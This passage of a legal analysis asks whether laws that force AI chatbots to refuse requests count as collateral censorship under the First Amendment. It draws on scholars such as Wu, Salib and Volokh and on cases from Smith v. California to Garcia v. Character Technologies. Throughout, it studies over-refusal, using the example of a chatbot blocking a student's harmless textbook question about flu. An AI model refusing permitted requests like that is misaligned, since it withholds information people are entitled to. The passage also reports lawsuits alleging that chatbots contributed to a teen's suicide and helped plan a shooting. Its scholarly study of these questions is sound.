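Under Wu's theory, collateral censorship occurs only when an intermediary's incentives differ from the speaker's and the law treats the intermediary and the speaker alike.

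The incentives may be the same because the supposed intermediary is really an original speaker. Wu compares two people who passed on emails that others had written. One posted an email to online discussion groups during a dispute she was involved in. Wu treats her as a speaker, because she had the same reasons to post the email as its author had to write it. The other ran a moderated mailing list and forwarded a message to its members. Wu treats this person as an intermediary, whose reputation as a moderator didn't depend on any one message.

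A company can be a speaker in this sense too. Accusearch sold telephone records obtained from outside researchers. Customers ordered the records from Accusearch, and the records appeared to come from it, so Wu concludes that the company was speaking for itself. A chatbot's answer also appears to come from the company's product. If that makes the answer the developer's own speech, this exception would apply to mandated refusals.

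The other exception covers liability designed for intermediaries. After an adult sexually abused a thirteen-year-old girl who had used MySpace and claimed to be eighteen, the plaintiffs argued that the social network should have checked its users' ages. It makes no sense to give users that duty, since their own claims are the ones that need checking. There is therefore no "right" amount of caution by original speakers to compare with MySpace's.

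Such a law can still silence people, including adults who can't prove their age. Wu calls this direct censorship and thinks courts should test it under the First Amendment on its own terms. The age checks in Adam's Law and the GUARD Act fall into this group. So does SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework, because only a developer could have one.

A duty to refuse particular content is harder to classify. The suicide protocol in California's SB 243 looks like a duty designed for intermediaries, but by Wu's reasoning it is a rule about speech. Wu warns against relying on labels, because a claim that MySpace carelessly failed to catch a predator's messages would, in substance, make MySpace liable for the messages.

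A sixteen-year-old who writes about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* faces no penalty comparable to the company's, so there is no way to tell how much more speech the company suppresses than the student would under the same law. If a chatbot refuses to help with the essay, Wu's account suggests that the refusal is direct censorship. Balkin's definition is broader and could still count it as collateral if the student's speech is what the state wants to control. The distinction may not decide a court case, because direct censorship must also satisfy the First Amendment.

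Wu's model fits ordinary negligence law better, because in principle the same duty of care could apply to a person who gives dangerous advice and to a company whose chatbot does, so the two could at least be compared.

### Is it a prior restraint?

Balkin argues that pressure on digital companies recreates many of the problems of prior restraint. Under an old licensing system, a printer had to wait for permission from an official, who might decide in secret, and the delay hurt the printer but benefited the state. When an internet company blocks something, an employee or an algorithm decides without a hearing or a judge. Balkin calls this "digital prior restraint", though he accepts that it is not technically identical to the classic kind.

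Courts have required safeguards even where they allowed advance censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film board could review films before release only if the board had to prove that a film was unprotected and a court would rule promptly. The biology student has neither safeguard when a classifier blocks the question.

Mulligan (2013), in *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press*, goes further, arguing that rules which encourage collateral censorship do impose a prior restraint. The argument relies on reading the First Amendment's separate guarantee of freedom of the press as protecting the technology of mass communication. Someone who builds a printing press and lets anyone use it isn't expressing anything, but authors have little freedom of the press if the state can silence them by threatening the owner of the press. Mulligan concludes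 that intermediaries need more protection than authors, close to complete immunity.

This argument is harder to apply to chatbots because Mulligan is concerned with people who want to reach a large audience, and the student is asking a private question. The argument applies better when someone uses a model to write an article or pamphlet for publication.

### How much freedom does Congress have?

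Tushnet (2008), in *Power Without Responsibility*, disagrees that the Constitution requires broad immunity for intermediaries. American law already applies several different rules to them. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects websites from most state-law claims over their users' posts. A host can avoid copyright damages by removing material after a proper complaint, and it may face criminal charges for child pornography. Congress and the courts have generally treated these differences as policy choices, so Tushnet thinks Congress has wide latitude to change them.

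Tushnet also doubts that immunity does enough for users. In 2007, after pressure from activists, the blogging site LiveJournal deleted accounts that listed illegal acts among their "interests". The deleted accounts included those of abuse survivors and a group reading *Lolita*, though LiveJournal restored many of the accounts after an outcry. Tushnet suggests that companies should accept duties to their users in return for legal protection, perhaps including a fair procedure before they remove speech. An AI law could similarly let users appeal refusals.

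This argument justifies some mandated refusals better than others. Tushnet mainly discusses how far a company should be liable for its users' *unlawful* speech. Congress's latitude on that question does not imply that it can order companies to block lawful speech. Tushnet also considers protection from strict liability important, because a company can't foresee or control everything its users do. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability for products that people misuse in foreseeable ways would raise a similar concern.

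Legislatures can also reduce the collateral loss without granting complete immunity. Tushnet suggests limiting the remedy to a removal order, which would bring the penalty *L* in the model close to zero. Meyerson would make a carrier liable only if it took an active part in the illegal speech or knew that an independent tribunal had found the speech unprotected. That would keep *p* very low for a passive carrier until a tribunal rules. Both ideas work better for a post that stays online than for a chatbot's answer, which doesn't exist until someone asks for it and may do harm immediately.

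### Could users pay for the risk?

Some defenders of intermediary liability expect the market to correct intermediaries' excessive caution. Kreimer calls this the "Coasian" reply, after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can bargain around an inefficient legal rule if bargaining is easy. Douglas Lichtman and Eric Posner, two of the scholars Kreimer answers, suggest that customers will leave a provider that blocks too much, or that risky customers will pay more.

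Kreimer doubts that either will happen reliably. Students and employees often use whichever service their institution provides. Others don't know what their provider is blocking, or would lose too much by switching. A service funded by advertising may have no practical way to charge a user for a risky post.

Paying the host to take the risk can also be expensive. In the example of the employee's post, the host would want about $500 to cover its expected penalty. If the author could be sued as well, the author would still face another $500 of expected liability, and the two sums would equal the post's entire $1,000 value. A dissident who is willing to go to prison for an article can't use that willingness to compensate the host, and no payment is likely to persuade the host's managers to risk prison themselves.

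The bargain seems easier with a chatbot, because the student faces no penalty and a surcharge of just over nine cents would cover the developer's expected loss. But to set that price, the developer would have to know that the risk was one in a million and not one in a thousand. If it couldn't distinguish the student from more dangerous users, it would probably charge everyone who asked about virology more. Kreimer notes that low-risk customers then tend to leave, which raises the average risk and pushes the price up again. A legal rule that makes controversial subjects more expensive to discuss also raises its own First Amendment problem.

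OpenAI's special access for vetted biology researchers is a different kind of bargain, because vetting reduces the risk instead of compensating the company for it.

### The cheapest way to prevent harm

The most practical argument for intermediary liability is that the intermediary can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Economists call such a party the "least-cost avoider", and Wu cites Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley, who apply the principle to the internet. An anonymous user may be impossible to find or live beyond the reach of American courts, while the intermediary is easy to identify, has the technical means to block the speech, and can afford to compensate victims.

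The argument is at least as strong for AI developers. They decide how to train the model and can check a request before answering it. Suing the attacker after a biological attack would be a poor substitute for preventing it, even if the attacker could pay damages.

But preventing harm this way also suppresses lawful speech, and users bear most of that loss. In the chatbot example, if the possible harm is $100,000 and the risk is one in a million, refusing prevents ten cents of expected harm and costs the student $20. Wu accepts that the benefits of liability may sometimes outweigh the loss, so collateral censorship alone doesn't prove that immunity is the right policy.

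If the possible harm is $1 billion, the same risk amounts to $1,000 of expected harm, and refusing is worthwhile even after counting the student's full loss. But only the risk that the answer *adds* is relevant, and that may be close to zero for a fact the student could find in any textbook.

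## Whose speech does a refusal stop?

When a law leads a chatbot to refuse to answer the biology student's question about flu, the company is clearly under pressure, but whose speech has been stopped is less clear. The student asked the question and can ask it again. The developer probably never thought about that particular question, and the model that would have written the answer is software.

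Legal scholars have given four answers. An AI system's output may be the developer's speech, the user's speech, speech that people have a right to receive regardless of who produced it, or nobody's protected speech.

### The developer's speech

The argument that the speech is the developer's starts from the editorial choices that Barthold sees in a model's training data and guardrails. EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a developer who tells human raters during training to reward, or to penalise, answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change. Either way, the model's later answers on climate reflect a position that someone at the company chose.

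Most chatbot answers don't express a message from the developer. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, illustrates this in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) by contrasting chatbots with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border guard in a totalitarian state. The game's creator wanted to convey a message about the banality of evil, so the scenes had to fit it. The message would be lost if randomly generated scenes kept showing totalitarian rule as humane and wise. A chatbot's developer, however, wants a system that can write about anything, including things the developer knows nothing about. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, but Salib doubts that any engineer at OpenAI has a message about rootworms.

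According to Salib, training a model to have good values doesn't change this. A mother who has taught her daughter to be kind may be pleased when the girl says "I love Aunt Jennifer", but the mother hasn't herself said that she loves Aunt Jennifer, and may even dislike her.

Eugene Volokh prefers to compare the developer to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters and sets an editorial direction, and has First Amendment rights in articles it never planned. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), he sees no reason to treat a company differently because it shapes the output through training data and fine-tuning. But a newspaper's reporters are people with speech rights of their own. On Salib's reading of the Supreme Court's corporate speech cases, a company has only the speech rights of the people behind it, so it can't have a right in the rootworm answer when none of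 them does.

A reasonable middle position is that the developer's claim depends on how closely it directed the output. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reject protection for nearly everything that general-purpose models produce, but allow that an output may be speech when the developer steers the model towards it specifically, which they say takes more than an insignificant filter. By this test, a company that trained its model to take a particular position on climate has a fair claim to protection for the climate answers, but a poor one for the answer about flu.

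### The user's speech

In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Cass Sunstein (2024), a law professor at Harvard, considers a law that forbids people to use a chatbot to create text critical of the president. He writes that the government is then regulating a person, and the AI is only "the person's instrument". Volokh compares chatbots to cameras. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to record police officers in public. Someone who is filming hasn't said anything yet, but the footage may become part of what they say later, and so may a chatbot's draft.

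Salib objects that people usually prompt a chatbot because they want something they don't already have. Suppose Amber challenges her friend Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. Betty made the mistake, not Amber, because the poem is Betty's speech. Salib actually got the poem from GPT-4 and thinks the same analysis applies. If Amber then walks down the street chanting the poem, she adopts the words and they become her speech. But a law about what a model may produce doesn't stop her from chanting anything.

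This answer doesn't quite settle the question, because Amber can't adopt a poem that the model refused to write. Salib treats the missing poem as a lost input to her speech. Similarly, when the state punishes an official for leaking documents, newspapers lose stories they would have printed, but the state has not regulated the newspapers' speech.

Salib makes an exception for a user who asks a model to repeat a text word for word, or nearly so. The model then works as a scribe, and the words remain the user's. Salib regards such requests as edge cases, but elsewhere in the article he predicts that proofreading, suggested text and autocompletion in office software may soon account for more AI-written words than everything else. Autocompletion adds new words, but in proofreading the user supplies nearly all of the content. If the prediction is right, users have a strong claim to much of what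 models produce.

Even then, Salib would treat the model as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict it. Volokh thinks AI programs deserve the same full protection as the internet and social media.

### The right to receive information

Volokh's preferred argument doesn't depend on the speaker having rights. Americans have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, even though he has no constitutional rights. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson applied the same reasoning to AI in a 2023 article, which Henderson summarises in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). They rely on the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognised in several cases, three of them especially relevant here.

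A federal law once let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which involved an issue of the *Peking Review* that Corliss Lamont wanted to receive from China, the Supreme Court struck down this requirement because it limited the addressee's First Amendment rights. The publisher in China probably had none, since the Constitution generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. *Lamont* suggests that a listener can have a right even when the speaker doesn't. But people wrote the *Peking Review*, so the case doesn't show that a listener has a right when there is no human speaker.

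In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films at home and declared that the Constitution "protects the right to receive information and ideas". This goes further than *Lamont* in one respect, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene films. But the decision also relied on the privacy of the home, as Barthold concedes, and Stanley already had the films. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court refused to turn his right to keep such material into a right for others to sell it to willing adults. A mandated refusal likewise restricts the supplier.

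In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. The case is useful to chatbot users because a price list involves almost no self-expression, and the Court protected it largely for the sake of the people who would read it. However, the Court observed that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker, and found that one existed.

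None of these decisions settles what happens when no person composed the message. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that this doesn't matter, because courts have never required a human author and they protect corporate speech, anonymous speech and video games whose events depend on the player. But people wrote the corporate statements and anonymous pamphlets, and designed the games. Atkinson and colleagues say that no binding American precedent protects material created without significant, intentional human involvement. Both claims about precedent can be true, because courts rarely had reason to consider the question before chatbots.

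The other uncertainty is how strong a listener's right is when the speaker has no First Amendment rights. Salib accepts that Americans may have a right to hear an unprotected speaker but considers it weak, citing *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak. The Attorney General refused him a visa under a law against admitting advocates of communism. The Court agreed that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had given a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. If the same standard applied to chatbots, a legislature with a genuine safety reason could forbid a wide range of answers without facing strict scrutiny.

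According to Salib, Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* is a narrow decision about immigration. One of Salib's two replies relies on *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried and failed to deport a union organiser over communist activities. That was also an immigration case, but the organiser lived in the United States and so had speech rights. The comparison is suggestive at most, because courts may also treat deporting a resident differently from excluding a visitor.

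Salib's better example is *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration. California barred journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule without applying strict scrutiny. But the Court had recently protected prisoners' right to send uncensored letters, so journalists could still learn what a prisoner had to say.

*Lamont* is a problem for Salib's argument because the listener won, and the Court based its decision on the addressee's right to receive the magazine. A magazine is also more like a chatbot's answer than a visiting lecturer is. Salib reads the case as one about privacy and compelled speech, which may partly explain the outcome, since returning the card meant identifying oneself to the government as a reader of communist literature.

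Barthold anticipates a different objection, that people are entitled only to whatever information remains after the state has regulated models at the source. He answers with *Smith v. California*, where the Supreme Court reasoned that a burden on the bookseller becomes a burden on the reading public. The books in *Smith* had human authors, though, so the case doesn't solve the problem that a model's output has no human speaker.

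Sunstein says that it "remains an unanswered question" whether people have a First Amendment right to hear from AI, but he thinks courts should protect listeners because the government could otherwise forbid chatbots to criticise the president. Under Salib's standard, the government would need a legitimate reason for such a ban, and protecting the president from criticism is hardly one. But *Kleindienst* itself upheld a law that singled out advocates of one political doctrine, so the standard protects political speech rather weakly. This is a good reason to want a strong right to receive political arguments from a chatbot, but a weaker reason to want the same right for instructions for making a weapon.

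### Nobody's protected speech

Salib and Atkinson both conclude that a general-purpose model's output is not protected speech, but for different reasons. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a model has no intention to communicate, so its output isn't speech and users have "either weak or no" right to receive it. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument about intent in the Florida case discussed below.

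Salib rejects the claim that models merely parrot their training data, and is willing to treat their output as speech of a kind. But the speaker, the model, has no First Amendment rights. Salib compares it to Belgians speaking in Belgium, whom the First Amendment doesn't protect even when they seek the truth and contribute to democratic debate. Whether a model understands anything therefore matters little to Salib's argument.

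The argument from intent fits awkwardly with ordinary libel law, which Volokh expects to apply to chatbots because it depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. If a chatbot falsely reports that someone is an embezzler, the reader takes it as an accusation, whatever the model intended. It would be odd for a court to treat those words as speech when it holds the company liable but not when the company raises a First Amendment defence. Salib's argument avoids this problem because it doesn't deny that the output is speech.

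Salib would still protect people's interests in listening to a model and in using it as a tool, but under milder tests than strict scrutiny, because developers have imperfect control over their models. A law that penalised only the most dangerous chemical weapons instructions might survive strict scrutiny, but people can often trick a model into producing something very similar. Salib therefore favours a "buffer zone", in which a developer might also face penalties if its model helps someone make tear gas or rat poison.

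The legislature would have ordered the refusals inside the buffer zone, so they would not be accidental over-refusals. But Salib says that regulators should not forbid chemistry in general, and should target outputs that go beyond education and materially help with especially dangerous compounds. An equivalent rule for biology would probably allow an answer to the student's question about flu.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

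The first American court to face the question avoided answering it. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate celebrities and fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all of her claims because the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive.

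*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* is a May 21, 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on a request to dismiss the case. At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the case may continue.

The defendants won on one point when the court held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights as listeners. The court compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who couldn't buy beer. This would matter a great deal in a challenge to a mandated refusal, because a student who gets no answer about flu is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but the developer could bring the student's claim. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

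The company still had to show that the output was speech, and "at this stage" the court was "not prepared to hold" that it was. The defendants had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, which have both received First Amendment protection. But they hadn't explained how a chatbot's output resembled those things, or, in the court's words, "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The court also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where she asked whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful" has made an expressive choice of its own. The court thought Character.AI's output was more like that case.

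The two parts of the order are hard to reconcile. Barrett was asking about a platform's right to decide what it publishes, but Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to receive speech. A court that takes listeners' rights seriously should at least explain why those rights depend on a human choosing what is said. Law professor Eric Goldman also found the reasoning strange, noting in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that it was unclear what First Amendment role the company had if it didn't claim to be the publisher.

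The lawyers in Garcia argued about whether a listener's right needs a human speaker. Their best precedent was a 1983 federal appeals case about whether the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat needed a business licence. The appeals court said in a footnote that Blackie was not a "person" and had no right to free speech. Garcia's lawyers argued that without a person as the speaker, the listeners' claim failed too. The company's lawyers replied that the footnote "does not address a listener-rights argument at all", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company was right. The Garcia court cited the Blackie case only for the proposition that a chatbot isn't a person.

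The court let most of the lawsuit proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks. It did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and it did not decide which constitutional test would apply if the output is speech. It also did not find anyone liable for Sewell's death.

Character Technologies sought an early appeal on the speech question. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported the company and described AI as a pervasive tool for communication and finding information. EFF reports that the judge declined to send the question to an appeals court. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

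A lawsuit against OpenAI may produce a clearer answer. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, saying that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The case was still at an early stage in July 2026, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*

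### How the theory fits each answer

If the output is the developer's speech, the censorship is direct, even if it also harms users, as censoring a newspaper harms its readers. Critics of mandated refusals therefore have to be careful about combining arguments, because the more a developer insists that the output expresses its own views, the less it looks like an intermediary that the state is using to censor its users.

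The theory of collateral censorship fits best if the AI's output is the user's speech. That case matches Balkin's definition, and it also allows Wu's comparison with the original speaker if the same law could apply to the user.

If people only have a right to receive the output, the user still loses something the Constitution protects, but Wu's comparison lacks an original speaker. The flu answer has no human author whose caution could be compared with the developer's. The developer still has an incentive to be too cautious, because the answer is worth far more to the student than to the developer. A court could consider that excess caution when deciding whether a law restricts more information than necessary, without calling it collateral censorship.

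| Whose speech is the output? | What does a mandated refusal do? | Is it collateral censorship? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Censors the developer | No, it is direct | An answer on climate that the developer trained the model to give |
| The user's | Makes the developer suppress the user's words or message | Yes, most clearly when the same law also applies to the user | A translation of the user's letter; a satirical image |
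| Anyone's or no one's, but listeners have a right to it | Keeps information from the user | Only in a loose sense, since there is no original speaker | A factual question about flu |
| Nobody's, and any right to receive it is weak | Takes away a source or a tool | No | A synthesis plan for a weapon, on Salib's account |

Even if nobody has rights in the output, the user still has rights in the prompt. The student's question is human speech, and a law that punished people for asking it would face strict scrutiny. But a refusal normally withholds the reply without restricting the question, and the right to ask doesn't include a right to be answered. The student can ask a professor the same question, and the professor may also decline to answer.

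But some rules would affect the prompt itself. If a statute required developers to block any *request* that mentioned certain pathogens, the user's own words would trigger the restriction, even if a harmless answer was available. If a statute required developers to report such requests, people might stop asking, as teenagers might under the parental alerts in Adam's Law. A challenger could attack such rules as burdens on the user's speech without showing that the chatbot's reply is speech.

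### Four requests

The answer may also vary from one request to the next, even within a single conversation.

Suppose a tenant writes a letter in Spanish accusing a landlord of stealing deposits, and asks a chatbot to translate it into English for the local newspaper. The accusation and nearly everything else in the translation are the tenant's, so this comes close to Salib's exception for a scribe. Now suppose that a state imposes a $100,000 penalty for false accusations on both authors and AI developers, that publishing the letter is worth $500 to the tenant, and that the developer earns one cent from the translation. The tenant would accept up to a 1 in 200 risk of liability, but the developer would refuse if the risk exceeded 1 in 10 million. If the tenant has good evidence and the risk is 1 in 1,000, the tenant would publish but the developer would refuse to translate, which is collateral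 censorship in Wu's strict sense.

A satirical image is less clear-cut. Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of the mayor as a rooster crowing on top of a pothole. The joke is the user's, but the model decides how the rooster looks and may add details the user never imagined. Salib would say the cartoon becomes the user's speech only when the user adopts it, such as by posting it online. That seems too strict when the user has already worked out the cartoon's point. A cartoonist who gives an assistant the same instructions is surely expressing something, even before seeing the drawing. A refusal may keep the user from making the joke at all if they can't draw it themselves.

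The student who asks about flu wants to learn something, not convey a message, so the student's claim has to rest on the right to receive information. The claim is sympathetic because the answer is in any textbook and the student may later use it in an essay. But it depends on courts extending *Lamont* to a source with no human author, and the judge in *Garcia* wasn't ready to do so.

A user who asks for a plan to synthesize a chemical weapon is also asking for information, but their claim is much weaker. The user hasn't written the plan, and the developer presumably doesn't want to express it. If listeners have only the modest right that Salib describes, preventing mass murder is easily enough reason to require a refusal. If they have the stronger right that Volokh describes, the state would have to meet the same rules that apply when a person writes such instructions.

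## What do the cases on booksellers and internet hosts imply?

A developer usually doesn't know what its model will tell a particular user. American courts have dealt with similar ignorance since the 1950s, first among booksellers and later among companies that carried other people's messages. Traditionally, a distributor is liable for unlawful material only if it knew about the material or had reason to know. Lawyers call this requirement scienter. If the same rule protects AI developers, a state can't punish them for every dangerous answer their models give, so they have less reason to refuse the student's question about flu.

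### The bookseller who hadn't read the book

A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop. California's courts read it as imposing strict liability, so a seller was guilty even without knowing what was in the book. One shop owner was sentenced to jail, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959).

The Constitution doesn't protect obscene books, and the ordinance punished only sellers who had one, but the Court worried about the effect on lawful books. A seller who is liable for everything on his shelves will tend to stock only what he has inspected, and nobody can inspect very much. Suppose a shop has 5,000 titles, 20 of them obscene, and the owner has time to read 250. If the obscene titles are spread evenly, he finds one, keeps 249 books and sends back the rest. The shop has then lost 20 obscene books and 4,731 lawful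 ones. The Court called such self-censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered".

California had compared the ordinance to food laws, which punish a grocer for selling contaminated food even if the grocer was careful. The Court accepted strict liability for food but rejected it for books, because the Constitution protects the circulation of books. Anyone who wants to treat a chatbot's answer as a defective product, as the AI LEAD Act would, is in effect asking courts to treat the answer like food rather than like a book.

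The decision is narrower than its language suggests. The Court declined to decide what state of mind would be enough for a conviction, or whether a state could sometimes require a seller to investigate a book. It accepted that any obscenity law will make sellers somewhat cautious. It also noted that prosecutors can prove knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who saw the seller reading the book. Justice Felix Frankfurter added that a seller can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge of a book's contents. Justice Hugo Black, who wanted to forbid such laws, thought the victory might be Pyrrhic, since a legislature could add a few words requiring knowledge and go on punishing booksellers.

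The Supreme Court has since applied similar reasoning to people who write their own words. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him without having to show that he understood they were threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats of violence. The First Amendment doesn't protect true threats, but people who are unsure how others will read their words may keep quiet. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) had already ruled out liability without fault in libel suits by private individuals over matters of public concern, even for the publisher of the accusation.

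These two decisions matter for AI because the developer may lose the argument that it resembles a bookseller. It would then be more like an author, and authors also have some protection against strict liability.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

Rhode Island tried to control books without prosecuting anyone. Its Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, the main wholesale distributor of several publishers' paperbacks in the state, listing books and magazines it considered "objectionable" for readers under 18, including *Peyton Place*. The commission thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and told him that the police had copies of the list. An officer usually visited soon afterwards. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles and had his staff collect unsold copies from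 shops, which kept the books from adults as well.

In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the state argued that it was only advising booksellers and that Silverstein had been free to ignore the advice. The Supreme Court disagreed, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It held the scheme unconstitutional because the commission gave publishers no notice or hearing before it listed a book, and because no court reviewed the list.

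The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Eugene Volokh, one of the gun-rights group's lawyers, posted long extracts from the opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and raised several technical violations unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly offered to pursue them less if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion, and that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to pursue them.

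To decide whether officials have moved from persuasion to coercion, courts look at the power they hold, the wording they use and how the recipient reacts. An attorney general may publicly criticise a chatbot for discussing suicide, but privately offering to drop an unrelated investigation if the chatbot stops is probably coercion. Most real letters fall between these two examples. A letter that threatens to enforce a valid law is harder to challenge, although under *Vullo* officials can't use even genuine violations to pressure a company into suppressing protected speech.

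A plaintiff who wins on the principle may still get no remedy. After the NRA's case went back to the lower courts, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against Vullo in 2025 because it found the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted to make her personally liable.

Mandated refusals may also be harder to challenge in court. *Bantam Books* explains that a distributor who loses a few titles has little financial reason to sue, so the publishers had to be able to sue themselves. When an AI refuses to answer a student's question about flu, there is no publisher to sue, the developer loses only one reply of little value, and the student may not even know that officials were involved.

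### How Congress came to pass Section 230

Early internet companies asked courts to treat them like bookshops, with mixed success. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York considered a libel claim over *Rumorville*, an online gossip newsletter about journalists. One outside firm wrote it, another managed the CompuServe forum that carried it, and CompuServe didn't review it before it appeared. Relying partly on *Smith*, the court compared CompuServe to a library or news-stand and dismissed the claim because the company neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

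*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) reached the opposite result. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and appointed people to enforce its guidelines. A New York state court held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, with a publisher's liability for libel. Prodigy, which had tried to moderate its service, was therefore worse off than the company that hadn't reviewed its content.

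Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its central provision bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that *another* information content provider supplied. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The law doesn't apply to federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

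Section 230 left some doubt about whether it protected distributors that had received a complaint. In 1995, shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. At one point he got an abusive call about every two minutes. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The court reasoned that if notice created liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and removing the post would always be safer. Wu makes the same point.

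*Zeran* gives much more protection than *Smith*, which would let a state punish a bookseller who knew what he was selling. The extra protection comes from a statute, so Congress can take it away. It also left Zeran without any remedy, because he couldn't identify the person who had placed the advertisements.

### 1.19 million innocent websites

Courts can rarely measure how much lawful speech a company suppresses out of caution. A federal district court did so in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), the case Kreimer describes about a Pennsylvania law that made internet providers block child pornography. The court found that providers had blocked more than 1,190,000 innocent websites while trying to block fewer than 400. The challengers had alleged more than 1.5 million innocent sites blocked. The court's figure depends on a database that both sides accepted as only a "rough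 approximation" of how many sites shared an address.

Shared addresses caused much of the damage. Thousands of unrelated websites can use the same IP address, so a provider that blocks the address blocks them all. Laura Blain ran a site for a community centre in rural Pennsylvania, and it became unreachable when her provider blocked another site at the same IP address. At least 15,574 other sites shared that address. Blain and her hosting company spent days looking for a technical fault before the provider discovered the cause.

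Pennsylvania argued that the providers were responsible for the overblocking, because the statute covered only child pornography, which has no constitutional protection, and let each company choose how to block it. The court rejected this defence. If a speech law offers several ways to comply, and most companies reasonably choose one that burdens protected speech, the burden counts against the law. The state had also declined to tell providers whether any particular filtering method would comply.

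The law failed even intermediate scrutiny. Pennsylvania had no evidence that the blocks reduced child abuse, and users could get around them with an anonymous proxy server, which fetches a page on the user's behalf. The law's procedures were also defective, because a judge could order a block on probable cause without hearing from the website's owner.

Critics of mandated refusals may find the court's answer to the "own doing" defence the most useful part of the case. A state that outlawed weapons instructions would probably argue that nobody told the developer to block questions about flu. Under *Pappert*, that argument fails if blocking those questions was a reasonable way to comply.

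But "reasonable" would be hard to establish for AI. Pennsylvania's preferred method, blocking individual pages, wasn't practical for the providers at the time, and the court judged the law by the technology that existed then. AI developers have more precise tools. A state could point to Anthropic's rewritten biology classifier as proof that a company with a less precise classifier was refusing more than it needed to. The company could reply that Anthropic made the change when no statute imposed heavy fines for a mistake.

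The Pennsylvania court also noted that a company can remove a page from its *own* server without affecting any other site. A developer runs its own model, but the model doesn't store each answer as a separate page that the developer could delete. A textbook account of how flu spreads and advice on making it spread more easily draw on much of the same learned material, so a developer that restricts the advice may also damage the textbook account.

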